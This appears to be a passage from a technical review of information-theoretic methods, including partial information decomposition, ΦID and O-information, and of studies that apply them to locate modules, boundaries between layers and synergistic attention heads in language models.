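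A two-unit example shows how this differs from a boundary between units. At each step, A becomes half of B's last value plus noise, and B becomes half of A's last value plus noise, where the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance. Neither unit is dynamically independent, because knowing the other's past improves the prediction of its next value by 0.16 bits. But the sum of the two is dynamically independent, because it is always half its last value plus noise, and knowing A and B separately does not improve the prediction. The difference between them is also dynamically independent, because it is always minus half its last value plus noise, so the system can be divided into the sum and the difference but not into A and B.

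Dynamical independence is a weaker condition than it looks. Fresh coin tosses satisfy it perfectly, because neither their own past nor anything else predicts them. *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that a noise process can be dynamically independent without having any causal structure. Researchers therefore also need to check that a candidate module predicts itself well, or that silencing it affects performance on the task.

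Independent processes can be nested. If $Y$ is independent of the units and $Z$ is calculated from $Y$ and independent of it, then $Z$ is also independent of the units. An independent process can have parts that are not themselves independent. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), which proposed a similar search using Granger causality, notes that several large-scale variables can be more independent together than separately. One would expect this of a module whose parts influence one another but receive little influence from outside.

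Finding these processes is difficult because there are infinitely many ways to combine continuous units. For linear systems, Barnett and Seth calculate the transfer entropy exactly and use numerical optimisation to lower it. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) reports that, as of early 2024, researchers had applied the framework only to linear systems. *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* (Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a simulated neural system with five nodes. A language model layer, by comparison, has thousands of units. A deterministic network also requires a different definition, because the entropies used to calculate transfer entropy are not well defined for it.

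### Boundaries between layers

An obvious way to look for module boundaries in a language model is layer by layer, from the first to the last. Two studies from 2025 divide the layers into stages, though neither calculates Φ.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) place a boundary where the rate at which layers lose information about the input changes sharply. They predict two boundaries, separating early layers that handle wording, middle layers that handle syntax and meaning, and late layers that handle longer passages. They acknowledge that their argument for exactly two is heuristic.

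The problem with deterministic networks also affects this definition. Unless two of the 3,631 Wikipedia paragraphs in the study produce exactly the same activity, every layer carries the same 11.8 bits about the input, so the rate of information loss is zero throughout and the definition gives no boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues combined three other signals instead of estimating this information directly. They measured how much neighbouring layers differ in how they arrange the same inputs, in how accurately small classifiers can read linguistic features from them, and in their attention patterns. They then looked for peaks in a weighted sum of the three measures, and repeated the search on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to see how much the peaks moved.

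| Model | Layers | First boundary (95% interval) | Second boundary (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 (2–24) | 23 (8–30) |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 (3–29) | 28 (11–37) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 (2–24) | 26 (9–30) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 (3–62) | 55 (16–76) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 (3–23) | 12 (9–30) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 (2–2) | 9 (6–8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 (2–21) | 24 (9–26) |
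| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 (3–36) | 28 (12–45) |

All eight models had two prominent peaks. In the four Llama models, the first peak came 31–41% of the way through the network, even though the largest model was ten times the size of the smallest. In the Qwen models, it came at 5–25%. The consistency within the Llama family is the best evidence that the boundaries reflect something real.

The intervals are much less encouraging. In seven of the eight models they span at least 17 layers, and in Llama-3-70B they cover about three quarters of the network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions. That may be right, but their definition requires a sharp change. Only Qwen1.5-14B had narrow intervals, and its second boundary, at layer 9, lies outside its own interval.

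The three signals also give different locations for the same boundary. In Llama-3-70B, the second boundary is at layer 77 according to the comparison of neighbouring layers, layer 55 according to the linguistic classifiers, and layer 28 according to the attention patterns. Across the models, the signals for the second boundary differ by 16 layers on average.

Zhang and colleagues then added noise to one segment at a time. In Llama-2-13B, noise in the first segment raised the number of grammar errors per text from 0.33 to 13.18, while noise in the middle segment raised it only to 0.35. Early layers matter more for grammar in this model, but a boundary a few layers away might have given the same result. The proper control is to place the boundaries at random. With 20 random placements per model, the real boundaries did no better by the researchers' test in any of the eight models, and random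 boundaries had larger average effects in three. Zhang and colleagues say that 20 placements are too few to detect a difference and that the causal importance of the boundaries remains unconfirmed.

### Where information about the answer peaks

*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) measured how much information hidden states carry about the next token, instead of the input, in GPT-2 small and medium, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its estimator compares every pair of examples and gives a high score if examples with similar hidden states also have similar target tokens. The score typically rose through the early layers, peaked before the last few, and then fell.

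The researchers examined GPT-2 small most closely, using an arithmetic task. The model received nine numbers that increased by a fixed step and wrapped around after 12, like hours on a clock, with irrelevant numbers mixed in, and had to predict the tenth. In the unfamiliar version, the sequences wrapped around at other values. The researchers also read the model's answer directly from each layer.

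| Layer | Information score | Accuracy, familiar version | Accuracy, unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.25 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

Chang and colleagues call the peak a "generalization ridge". They think that layers up to the peak build features that transfer to new situations, and that later layers specialise in patterns from the training data. The accuracy figures fit this account, although after layer 10 accuracy fell by only 7 percentage points on the unfamiliar version, while it rose by 40 on the familiar version.

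The fall in the information score can't reflect an equally large loss of information. The familiar version has 13 equally likely answers, so reading the correct one from layer 12 with 93% accuracy requires at least 3.1 bits of information from that layer. The score of 0.02 therefore measures how the hidden states are arranged relative to the target tokens, not how much information the layer contains about the answer. As with the binned curves in the information-plane dispute, a change in geometry can look like a loss of information.

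The peak is more robust than the boundaries Zhang and colleagues drew. Its general shape stayed the same when they used two other similarity measures, different samples of test examples, and models trained from different random seeds. These checks rule out a sampling accident, but they all use the same kind of estimator, so they can't show that the score tracks true mutual information.

An intervention provides independent evidence that middle and late layers differ. Chang and colleagues froze the trained weights and learned one number per layer to strengthen or weaken that layer's contribution. The models relied less on their final layers when these numbers were fitted to unfamiliar data than when they were fitted to familiar data. In GPT-2 small, fitting to unfamiliar data raised accuracy on the unfamiliar arithmetic from 39% to 65% but lowered it on the familiar version from 100% to 72%.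 The late layers are therefore at least partly adapted to the training task, but changing all the layers at once doesn't locate a boundary between two of them.

The peak also moved when the task changed. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 50-token news summaries, with the whole reference summary as the target instead of a single token, the score peaked in early to middle layers. A boundary placed at the peak would therefore divide the same model in different places depending on what researchers ask it to predict.

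## Separating redundant from synergistic information

A Φ of 0 can mean that two units never interact, or that the information they exchange cancels out the information they both hold. Mutual information and transfer entropy also combine different things in one number. Suppose Y is a fair bit, and two hidden units each copy it with a 10% error rate. Each unit then shares 0.53 bits with Y, whether or not the two units make the same errors. If they always make the same errors, the pair also carries 0.53 bits about Y, so one unit is redundant. If they make errors independently, the pair carries 0.74 bits.

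### Four parts and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to separate these contributions. For two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a target $Y$, it splits the information into four parts:

- Redundancy, $R$, is information that each source carries on its own.
- Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is information that only one of the sources carries. It accounts for two of the four parts.
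- Synergy, $S$, is information available only from reading both sources together.

In a classifier, the sources could be two hidden units and the target could be the image's label. The parts have to add up to three quantities that researchers can measure:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) = U_1 + S$. Transfer entropy has this form, with the target's own past as $X_2$, so it adds a source's unique information to its synergy with the target's past. This is why it couldn't distinguish a copy gate from an XOR gate with feedback. Both scored 1 bit, but the bit is unique information for the copy gate and synergy for the XOR gate.

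If no part can be negative, the equations determine all four parts in two simple cases. If both sources are copies of $Y$, a fair bit, all three measured quantities are 1 bit. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $U_2 + S = 0$, so both are zero. The second equation then gives $R = 1$, and the first gives $U_1 = 0$. If $Y$ is the XOR of two independent fair bits, the first two quantities are 0 and the third is 1 bit, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all 0 and $S = 1$.

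For an AND gate, the equations have many solutions. Each input shares 0.31 bits with the output, and the pair shares 0.81 bits. If redundancy is 0, each input has 0.31 bits of unique information and synergy is 0.19. If redundancy is 0.31, there is no unique information and synergy is 0.50. Any value in between also works, because three equations can't fix four unknowns. Only the difference between synergy and redundancy is certain:

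$$S - R = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y).$$

Researchers therefore have to add a definition of one part, usually redundancy.

### Rules for redundancy

For each outcome of the target, Williams and Beer's rule takes the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide about that outcome. It then averages these minimums over all outcomes.

Suppose there are three equally common classes of image, 0, 1 and 2. Unit 1 is on only for class 2, and unit 2 is on only for class 1. If the image belongs to class 2, unit 1 identifies it, which provides $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Unit 2 is off, which leaves two possible classes and provides 0.58 bits. The smaller amount is 0.58 bits for every class, so redundancy is 0.58 bits. Each unit shares 0.92 bits with the class, so each has 0.33 bits of unique information. Synergy is also 0.33 bits.

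The minimum-mutual-information rule, or MMI, takes the minimum after averaging instead of before:

$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

The minimum mutual information (MMI) rule comes from *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014), which studied normally distributed variables. Under this rule, synergy is whatever the pair provides beyond the better of the two sources. In the example, MMI gives a redundancy of 0.92 bits, no unique information and 0.67 bits of synergy. The synergy is twice as high because MMI does not account for the two units identifying different classes.

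The synergy given by minimum mutual information (MMI) can include information that doesn't require combining the sources. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $Y$ record both of them. Each source provides 1 bit about $Y$ and the pair provides 2, so MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. But the sources have nothing in common, and each bit of $Y$ can be read from a single source. Williams and Beer's rule gives the same answer, because each source provides 1 bit about every outcome. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that their rule doesn't fully capture redundancy, because it compares how much information the sources provide without checking whether it is the same information, and proposed a replacement.

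Suppose each source has two bits, one shared with the other source and one of its own, and $Y$ consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the other two. The measured quantities are again 1, 1 and 2 bits, but the natural answer is now 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. A rule that uses only these three quantities must therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares definitions on examples like these. The two extremes are Hi-Fi, which assigns as little redundancy and synergy as the equations allow, so at least one of them is always zero, and MMI, which assigns as much of both as possible. BROJA, named after its authors' initials, uses more than the three quantities. It keeps each source's relationship with the target fixed, lets the relationship between the sources vary, and sets redundancy to the largest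 value of $R - S$ that this allows.

| Target | Hi-Fi | BROJA | Williams and Beer | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| XOR | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| AND | 0 / 0.19 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.50 |
| Both of two independent bits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Shared bit and XOR | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Three classes | 0.25 / 0 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.92 / 0.67 |

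*Redundancy / synergy, in bits.*

BROJA gives the expected answer in both cases that the three quantities can't distinguish. But *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) notes that BROJA is limited to two sources, and that critics say it overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between them.

The argument for MMI is that the choice of measure matters less for normally distributed data. MMI, BROJA and Williams and Beer's rule all agree if both sources and a single-number target are jointly normal. But Hi-Fi still differs, and hidden-unit activity is often far from normal.

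Some conclusions hold under every definition that rules out negative parts. Van Santen and colleagues show that the AND gate has between 0.19 and 0.50 bits of synergy. They also show that if one source provides more information than the other, its unique information must be at least as large as the difference. A study could report the whole range instead of a single value to show whether its conclusion depends on the definition.

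### Why no rule meets every requirement

Researchers have tried to settle on a definition of redundancy by listing requirements that any definition should meet. One requirement, the identity property, is that if the target is a copy of both sources, their redundancy should equal the mutual information between them. Two independent bits would then have no redundancy. This seems right for two units that each remember their own past and ignore the other's, because neither unit's past provides information about the other's future.

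Another common requirement is that renaming outcomes shouldn't change the result. If the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 are renamed A, B, C and D, nothing about the target suggests that it consists of two separate bits. Liardi and colleagues describe an argument that independent sources can have redundancy in this case. If the outcome is A, each source rules out the same amount of probability for the alternatives, so they provide the same information about whether the outcome is A.

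*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that the identity property is incompatible with Williams and Beer's basic requirements if no part may be negative. The three sources in the proof are two independent fair bits and their XOR. The target consists of all three but contains only 2 bits of information, because any two of the sources determine the third.

The identity property sets the redundancy between any two sources to zero, because every pair is independent. But each source's bit can also be recovered from the other two sources together, so 1 bit is available either from that source alone or from the other two combined. These three parts, one for each source, add up to 3 bits, but the total information is only 2 bits, so some other part has to be negative.

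Different definitions violate different requirements. Both MMI and Williams and Beer's rule violate the identity property. Some newer definitions allow negative parts, which are interpreted as misinformation, and under one proposal the results depend on the names of the outcomes. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

### Following information from one step to the next

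PID allows only one target, but when two units are recorded over time, the next state of each unit is a target. PID can show that both units hold a piece of information now, but not whether one or both will hold it at the next step. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) extends PID to track both units' next states. The method is called integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, and *Beyond integrated information* (2019) contains an early version.

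At any time step, information about units A and B can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic. It can take any of these four forms at the next step, which gives 16 combinations. If information is unique to A at one step and unique to B at the next, it has moved from A to B. If it is redundant at both steps, both units have kept it.

The 16 combinations show what whole-minus-sum Φ measures. The whole system's information about its future includes each combination once. A's information about its own future includes the four combinations in which A holds the information by itself at both steps, either uniquely or redundantly. The same is true of B. Subtracting both amounts from the whole removes the persistent redundancy twice:

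| Now | Next: redundant | Next: unique to A | Next: unique to B | Next: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Unique to A | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Unique to B | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Synergistic | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

*How many times Φ counts each combination.*

Φ is therefore the sum of transfer between the units and every form of synergy, minus persistent redundancy. Mediano and colleagues give three systems that each have a Φ of 1 bit, but for different reasons. In the first, B copies A's last value. In the second, A becomes the XOR of A and B. In the third, both units take new random values at each step, but whether they match never changes. The third system has no transfer entropy in either direction, and neither unit predicts its own future, so a pairwise map would show two unrelated units.

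### A revised Φ

Mediano and colleagues correct Φ by adding the persistent redundancy back. ΦID has 15 equations for its 16 unknowns, so this redundancy also needs a definition, and they extend MMI. The revised measure is

$$\Phi_R = \Phi + \min_{i,j} I(M^i_t;\, M^j_{t+1}),$$

where the minimum is over four quantities, namely each part's information about its own next state and about the other part's next state.

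If two units hold the same persistent bit, all four quantities are 1 bit, so the score rises from −1 to 0. The correction also works for the units that exchange one bit at each step and both hold the same two persistent bits. The smallest of their four quantities is 2 bits, so the score rises from 0 to 2 bits, which is the amount of information the units exchange.

The correction only partly solves the problem of boundaries that separate near-copies. In the earlier four-unit example, the cut that separated A from its copy, B, scored −1, and the cut that kept them together scored 0. With $\Phi_R$, both cuts score 0. The measure no longer favors separating A from B, but it doesn't favor keeping them together either, because shared information doesn't count as integration.

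MMI causes the same problem here as in PID. Suppose A and B exchange one bit at each step, and each also keeps a private bit. Φ is 2 bits, which is correct. All four quantities in the minimum are 1 bit, so $\Phi_R$ is 3 bits, even though only 2 bits cross between the units and they have nothing in common.

In a simulation of the whole human brain, Φ became strongly negative at the connection strength where average firing rose sharply, while $\Phi_R$ was positive and peaked. Mediano and colleagues consider the $\Phi_R$ result more plausible because the simulation best matches recordings of awake people at about this strength.

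### What transfer entropy contains

Transfer entropy from A to B combines four of the 16 terms:

| Now | Next | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to A | Unique to B | The information moves from A to B |
| Unique to A | Redundant | A keeps the information and B gains it |
| Synergistic | Unique to B | B gains information that required both units |
| Synergistic | Redundant | Both units gain information that required both |

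Only the first is a simple transfer. The last also counts towards the transfer entropy from B to A, so adding the transfer entropies in both directions counts it twice.

Mediano and colleagues tested the distinction on recordings of breathing and heart rate from 40 healthy people. Transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than in the other direction, as expected. But simple transfer didn't differ significantly between the directions. Most of the difference in transfer entropy came from synergistic information that became unique to one of the signals.

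They also analysed 1,053 sets of time series from biological, physical, social and simulated systems. Variables that sent more transfer entropy tended to predict their own futures better, with an average correlation of 0.17. When the researchers controlled for information that one variable keeps while another gains it, the correlation fell to −0.001. The two measures were therefore correlated on average because this information counts as both storage and transfer. This overlap matters when classifying units in a network as storing or sending information.

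Synergy doesn't show that two units interact, either. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) studied simulations of coupled random walkers. With MMI, both synergy and redundancy fell as the coupling became stronger. Synergy as a share of the total rose with coupling only when the researchers perturbed the system. The paper concludes that synergy under MMI is more a measure of how far variables complement each other than of interaction between them.

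*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the ΦID paper, adds two limits. Like transfer entropy, ΦID describes prediction rather than causation unless the data come from interventions. It can also miss effects when a system's future depends on more than its present state, as it does for the activity of attention heads.

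### Too many terms

The number of PID terms grows extremely fast with the number of sources, because information can be available in many more ways. With three sources, for example, it can be available from either the first source alone or the second and third together. Each ΦID term pairs a PID term for the present with one for the next step, so the number of ΦID terms is the square of the number of PID terms, as *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) explains.

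| Units | PID terms | ΦID terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 18 | 324 |
| 4 | 166 | 27,556 |
| 5 | 7,579 | About 57 million |

With eight sources, partial information decomposition (PID) has more than $5 \times 10^{22}$ terms. Riedl and Rosas describe how researchers can avoid calculating them all by calculating only the terms they need, using a simplified decomposition whose size grows linearly with the number of sources, or decomposing small subsets and combining the results.

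Pairs are the smallest subsets and the easiest to estimate, with only 16 ΦID terms each, but analyzing only pairs misses synergy among three or more units. For example, if a label is 1 when an odd number of three independent units are on, no pair of units provides any information about it, so all four PID parts are zero for every pair.

Another option is O-information, which gives a single score for a group of any size and doesn't need a target. For $n$ units,

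$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\big],$$

where $X_{-i}$ means all the units except the $i$-th. A positive score means that redundancy dominates, and a negative score means that synergy does. Three identical coins have a joint entropy of 1 bit, and each term in the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the score is 1. Three coins in an XOR relation have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and each term in the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1. Neural complexity gave these two systems the same score.

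For 20 units, O-information requires only 41 entropies, but 21 of them involve 19 or 20 units at once, so estimating them takes a lot of data. The score also measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so the two can cancel. For example, a group of six units made up of three identical coins and a separate XOR triple scores 0, the same as six independent coins.

Better estimators help measure information from data, but they don't settle how to define redundancy. *DIPHINE* (2026) uses diffusion models to estimate the quantities ΦID needs, but still relies on the extended MMI rule for redundancy.

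### Results from small networks

Researchers have used these decompositions to study how small networks change as they learn. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, found two phases of training. In a short first phase, the hidden units learned redundant information about the target. In the second, they specialised, and each learned unique information. In smaller networks, individual units learned more specific information about particular features of the input.

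*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations Based on Partial Information Decomposition* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines "representational complexity" as the average number of units that must be read at once to obtain a piece of information about the label. A copied bit scores 1, because one unit is enough, and an XOR scores 2, because both units are needed. In image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, complexity fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next, so information about the label became easier to read from a few units.

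The value of this measure depends on the definition of redundancy. For an AND gate, it would be 1.23 with Hi-Fi and 1.62 with MMI. Scores from studies that use different definitions therefore can't be compared, although a trend within one study may still hold under several definitions.

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks solving multiple tasks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) examines which kinds of task produce synergy. Riedl and Rosas summarise this line of work as showing that synergy increases as networks learn diverse tasks, and that tasks that require combining inputs depend on synergistic neurons. This dependence is stronger evidence than a high synergy score alone because it connects the score to performance. Proca and colleagues also found that dropout increased redundancy, which fits Lange and colleagues' suggestion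 that dropout makes units behave like near-copies.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures Reveal Grokking Is an Emergent Phase Transition*, studied networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later perform well on new ones. They measured synergy and redundancy among groups of neurons during training, and identified distinct phases that helped predict when the improvement would come. They attribute the improvement to synergistic interactions. The timing fits this explanation, but many other properties of a network also change before it generalises. Testing the explanation would require preventing the synergy and checking whether the improvement still occurs.

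Redundancy can also be useful. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) applies PID to single neurons in a recurrent network that stores patterns and retrieves them from incomplete cues. It treats the signals a neuron receives from the rest of the network as one source and the neuron's output as the target, and proposes maximising redundancy as a learning principle. This makes sense for memory because a neuron can restore a missing part of a pattern only if other neurons also carry information about it.

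## Synergistic and redundant regions in large language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied ΦID to whole language models. They reported that attention heads tend to be synergistic in the middle layers and redundant in the early and late layers. They call the middle region a "synergistic core", a term from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a study of brain scans whose approach they follow. They also silenced, disturbed and retrained heads to test whether the model depends on the core.

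### Ranking the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated attention heads as the units in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts as the units in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, abstract or creative thinking, and social situations. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt, and each token counted as one time step. A head's activity at each step was the length of its output vector.

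They used two of ΦID's 16 terms, persistent synergy (information that is synergistic both now and at the next step) and persistent redundancy (information that is redundant at both steps). They calculated both for every pair of heads, or 44,850 pairs in a model with 300 heads. They then combined each head's scores across all its pairs and ranked the heads by how far synergy outweighed redundancy.

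Ranks compare heads only within the same model, so some heads will rank high even if there is little synergy anywhere in it. The finding therefore shows where the high-ranking heads are but doesn't measure how much synergy the model contains.

### A pattern that appears with training

High-ranking heads were concentrated in the middle layers of all the model families. DeepSeek V2 Lite's experts had the same pattern, so it isn't specific to attention heads. *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) cites the result to support a theory of consciousness.

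The pattern is absent in randomly initialised networks, so the architecture can't produce it without training. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also examined published copies of Pythia-1B from many stages of its training. The pattern was missing early on and became stronger as training continued, although they followed its growth in only this one model.

The heads may not become important when the pattern appears. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) examined whether groups of heads develop a recognisable attention pattern at the same point in training that silencing them starts to harm the model. In two models, silencing heads that attend to the first token did harm about 2 billion training tokens before their attention pattern formed. At one stage of training, heads that attend to the previous token had a sharp pattern, but silencing them had no measurable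 effect. A similar comparison for Pythia-1B would require silencing the high-ranking heads at each stage.

### Synergy without interaction

Two heads can have a high synergy score even if they are unrelated. The table gives the scores for four pairs of on/off units under the MMI rule, which sets redundancy to the amount of information that the less informative source provides.

| Pair of units | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
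|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own independent bit | 2 | 0 |
| Each copies the other | 2 | 0 |
| Both hold the same persistent bit | 0 | 1 |
| Both change at random, but whether they match never changes | 1 | 0 |

*All values in bits.*

The units in the first row never interact, yet they have the same score as units that exchange all their information. Each unit provides 1 bit about the pair's future, and MMI counts these two different bits as 1 bit of redundancy. The same error occurs when the future states are the sources and the present is the target. Because the 16 terms have to add up to the correct totals, the error appears as extra persistent synergy. A rule that assigns no redundancy to independent bits, such as BROJA, would lower the first two scores to 0.

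The same happens with continuous values. If two unrelated heads each have normally distributed activity with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, their persistent synergy under MMI is 2.40 bits. The middle layers might therefore rank as synergistic because their heads vary slowly and independently, rather than because they combine information. This would still be a learned difference between layers, and it would fit the earlier finding from simulated random walkers that synergy under MMI reflects complementary variables more than interaction.

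It isn't entirely clear which rule the study used. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's rule, but Riedl and Rosas say it used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. Both rules give the scores in the table, so the problem exists under either one, but they can differ in other cases, such as the three-class example in the previous section. Williams and Beer's rule also covers only one target, so it must be extended to define persistent redundancy.

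The choice of rule also affects how to interpret the study's findings about networks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the redundancy scores as links in one network and the synergy scores as links in another. The redundancy network was more modular, while the synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that paths between units were generally shorter. In an unweighted network, global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of units, of 1 divided by the shortest path length, with pairs that have no path between them counted as 0.

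A similar contrast can arise even when heads exchange no information. Suppose heads A and B hold the same persistent bit, and heads C and D both hold a second, independent bit. Redundancy links A to B and C to D. Under MMI, synergy links each of A and B to each of C and D.

| Network | Links | Highest modularity score $Q$ | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A–B, C–D | 0.5 | 0.33 |
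| Synergy | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | 0 | 0.83 |

The synergy network looks well integrated even though the two pairs are unrelated. This doesn't prove that the language-model result has the same cause. Shifting each head's record in time by a different amount would test this, because it preserves each head's own persistence but breaks its relationship with other heads. If the synergy network kept its shape after the shift, interaction between heads couldn't explain it.

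Even if the synergy is real, the core isn't a module, meaning a group that depends less on outside units. A high rank means that a head's links are synergistic on average, and those links may lead anywhere in the model. The redundancy network divides into groups more clearly than the synergy network does.

### What the scores leave out

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length of an output vector is a simplification, since it leaves out the vector's direction. They also measure the vector before the model multiplies it by the head's output weights, so a head with a long vector may contribute little to the next layer if those weights are small.

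Riedl and Rosas add that the claims about synergy cover only pairs of heads, so the scores can miss synergy among three or more. The analysis also omits the feedforward blocks, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these blocks, which researchers think store factual knowledge, may contain more synergistic structure.

The scores measure information about the future length of two heads' output vectors, not about the model's answer. Riedl and Rosas themselves define a system as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. The ranking alone doesn't meet this standard, so the case that the core matters depends on the interventions.

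### Silencing and disturbing the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues silenced attention heads one after another, starting with the highest-ranking, and compared the effect with silencing heads in random order. They measured the effect by having the intact model write an answer, giving the same text to the model with silenced heads, and comparing the two models' probabilities for each next token. Using the same text prevents one changed word from altering everything that follows.

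The score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and ablated models' token probabilities. If the intact model gives two possible tokens a probability of 50% each and the ablated model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence at that position is 0.74 bits. Silencing heads in order of synergy changed the output more than silencing them at random.

This score measures change rather than harm, because a model can choose different words and still answer correctly. In a second experiment, the researchers tested performance directly by adding noise to the highest-ranked 25% of heads and running the model on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They report that the noise damaged performance disproportionately. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the high-ranking heads matter.

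The ablation results are weaker evidence that synergy is why removing these heads does damage. The researchers expected synergistic heads to be fragile because removing one unit destroys information that depends on both. But heads that each do a different job, without combining information, would also be hard to replace and could also have high synergy scores under MMI, so the results fit either explanation.

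Xu's study shows that groups of attention heads can have a strong statistical pattern without the model depending on them. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token, grouped heads whose focus rose and fell together, and silenced one group in each test. In two ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, this did more damage than silencing random heads. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the grouping was 3.05 standard deviations better than chance, yet silencing the chosen group slightly improved the model's predictions. This doesn't contradict the DeepSeek result, because Xu studied attention heads rather than experts, but it does mean that the pattern among DeepSeek's experts can't by itself show that the model depends on the high-ranking ones.

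### Training half of the heads

If the core is important for reasoning, training it should improve reasoning more than training other parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They trained only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half, or a random half.

The experiments used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and receives a reward for good ones. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 5,000 steps with eight attempts per step, and there were five runs for each choice of heads.

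Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH, with an effect size of about 1.4 over a random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half. Under supervised training, there was no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues connect these results to evidence that reinforcement learning helps models generalise, while supervised training encourages memorisation.

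The effect size here is Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a small correction for having few runs. It doesn't show how many more problems the model solved. If the runs had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, an effect size of 5.0 would mean a difference of less than 3 percentage points.

With only five runs per condition, the effect size of 1.4 is also very uncertain. Its rough 95% interval is 0.1 to 2.7, so the advantage over random heads could be very small or very large. The comparison with redundant heads is much more secure. The lack of a difference under supervised training is less informative, because with so few runs a true effect of 1.4 would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

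For each run, the researchers saved six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and reported the one with the highest MATH score, which tends to inflate the result. If all six were equally good, the highest score would be, on average, about 1.3 standard deviations of measurement error above the true level. The researchers did this for all three conditions, so it would explain the difference between them only if scores fluctuated more in one condition than in another. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on separate problems would rule this out.

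### Synergistic, or just in the middle?

The heads ranked highest for synergy are mostly in the middle layers, while a random set includes heads from every layer. The two groups therefore differ in both synergy and depth. The study has no control that compares high- and low-ranking heads at the same depth, so the synergy ranking may reflect little more than whether a head is in the middle layers.

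Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier research that found richer representations in middle layers, and other work in which concentrating parameters there gave the best performance. Training those layers might therefore have helped under reinforcement learning even if the researchers had chosen the heads by depth rather than by synergy.

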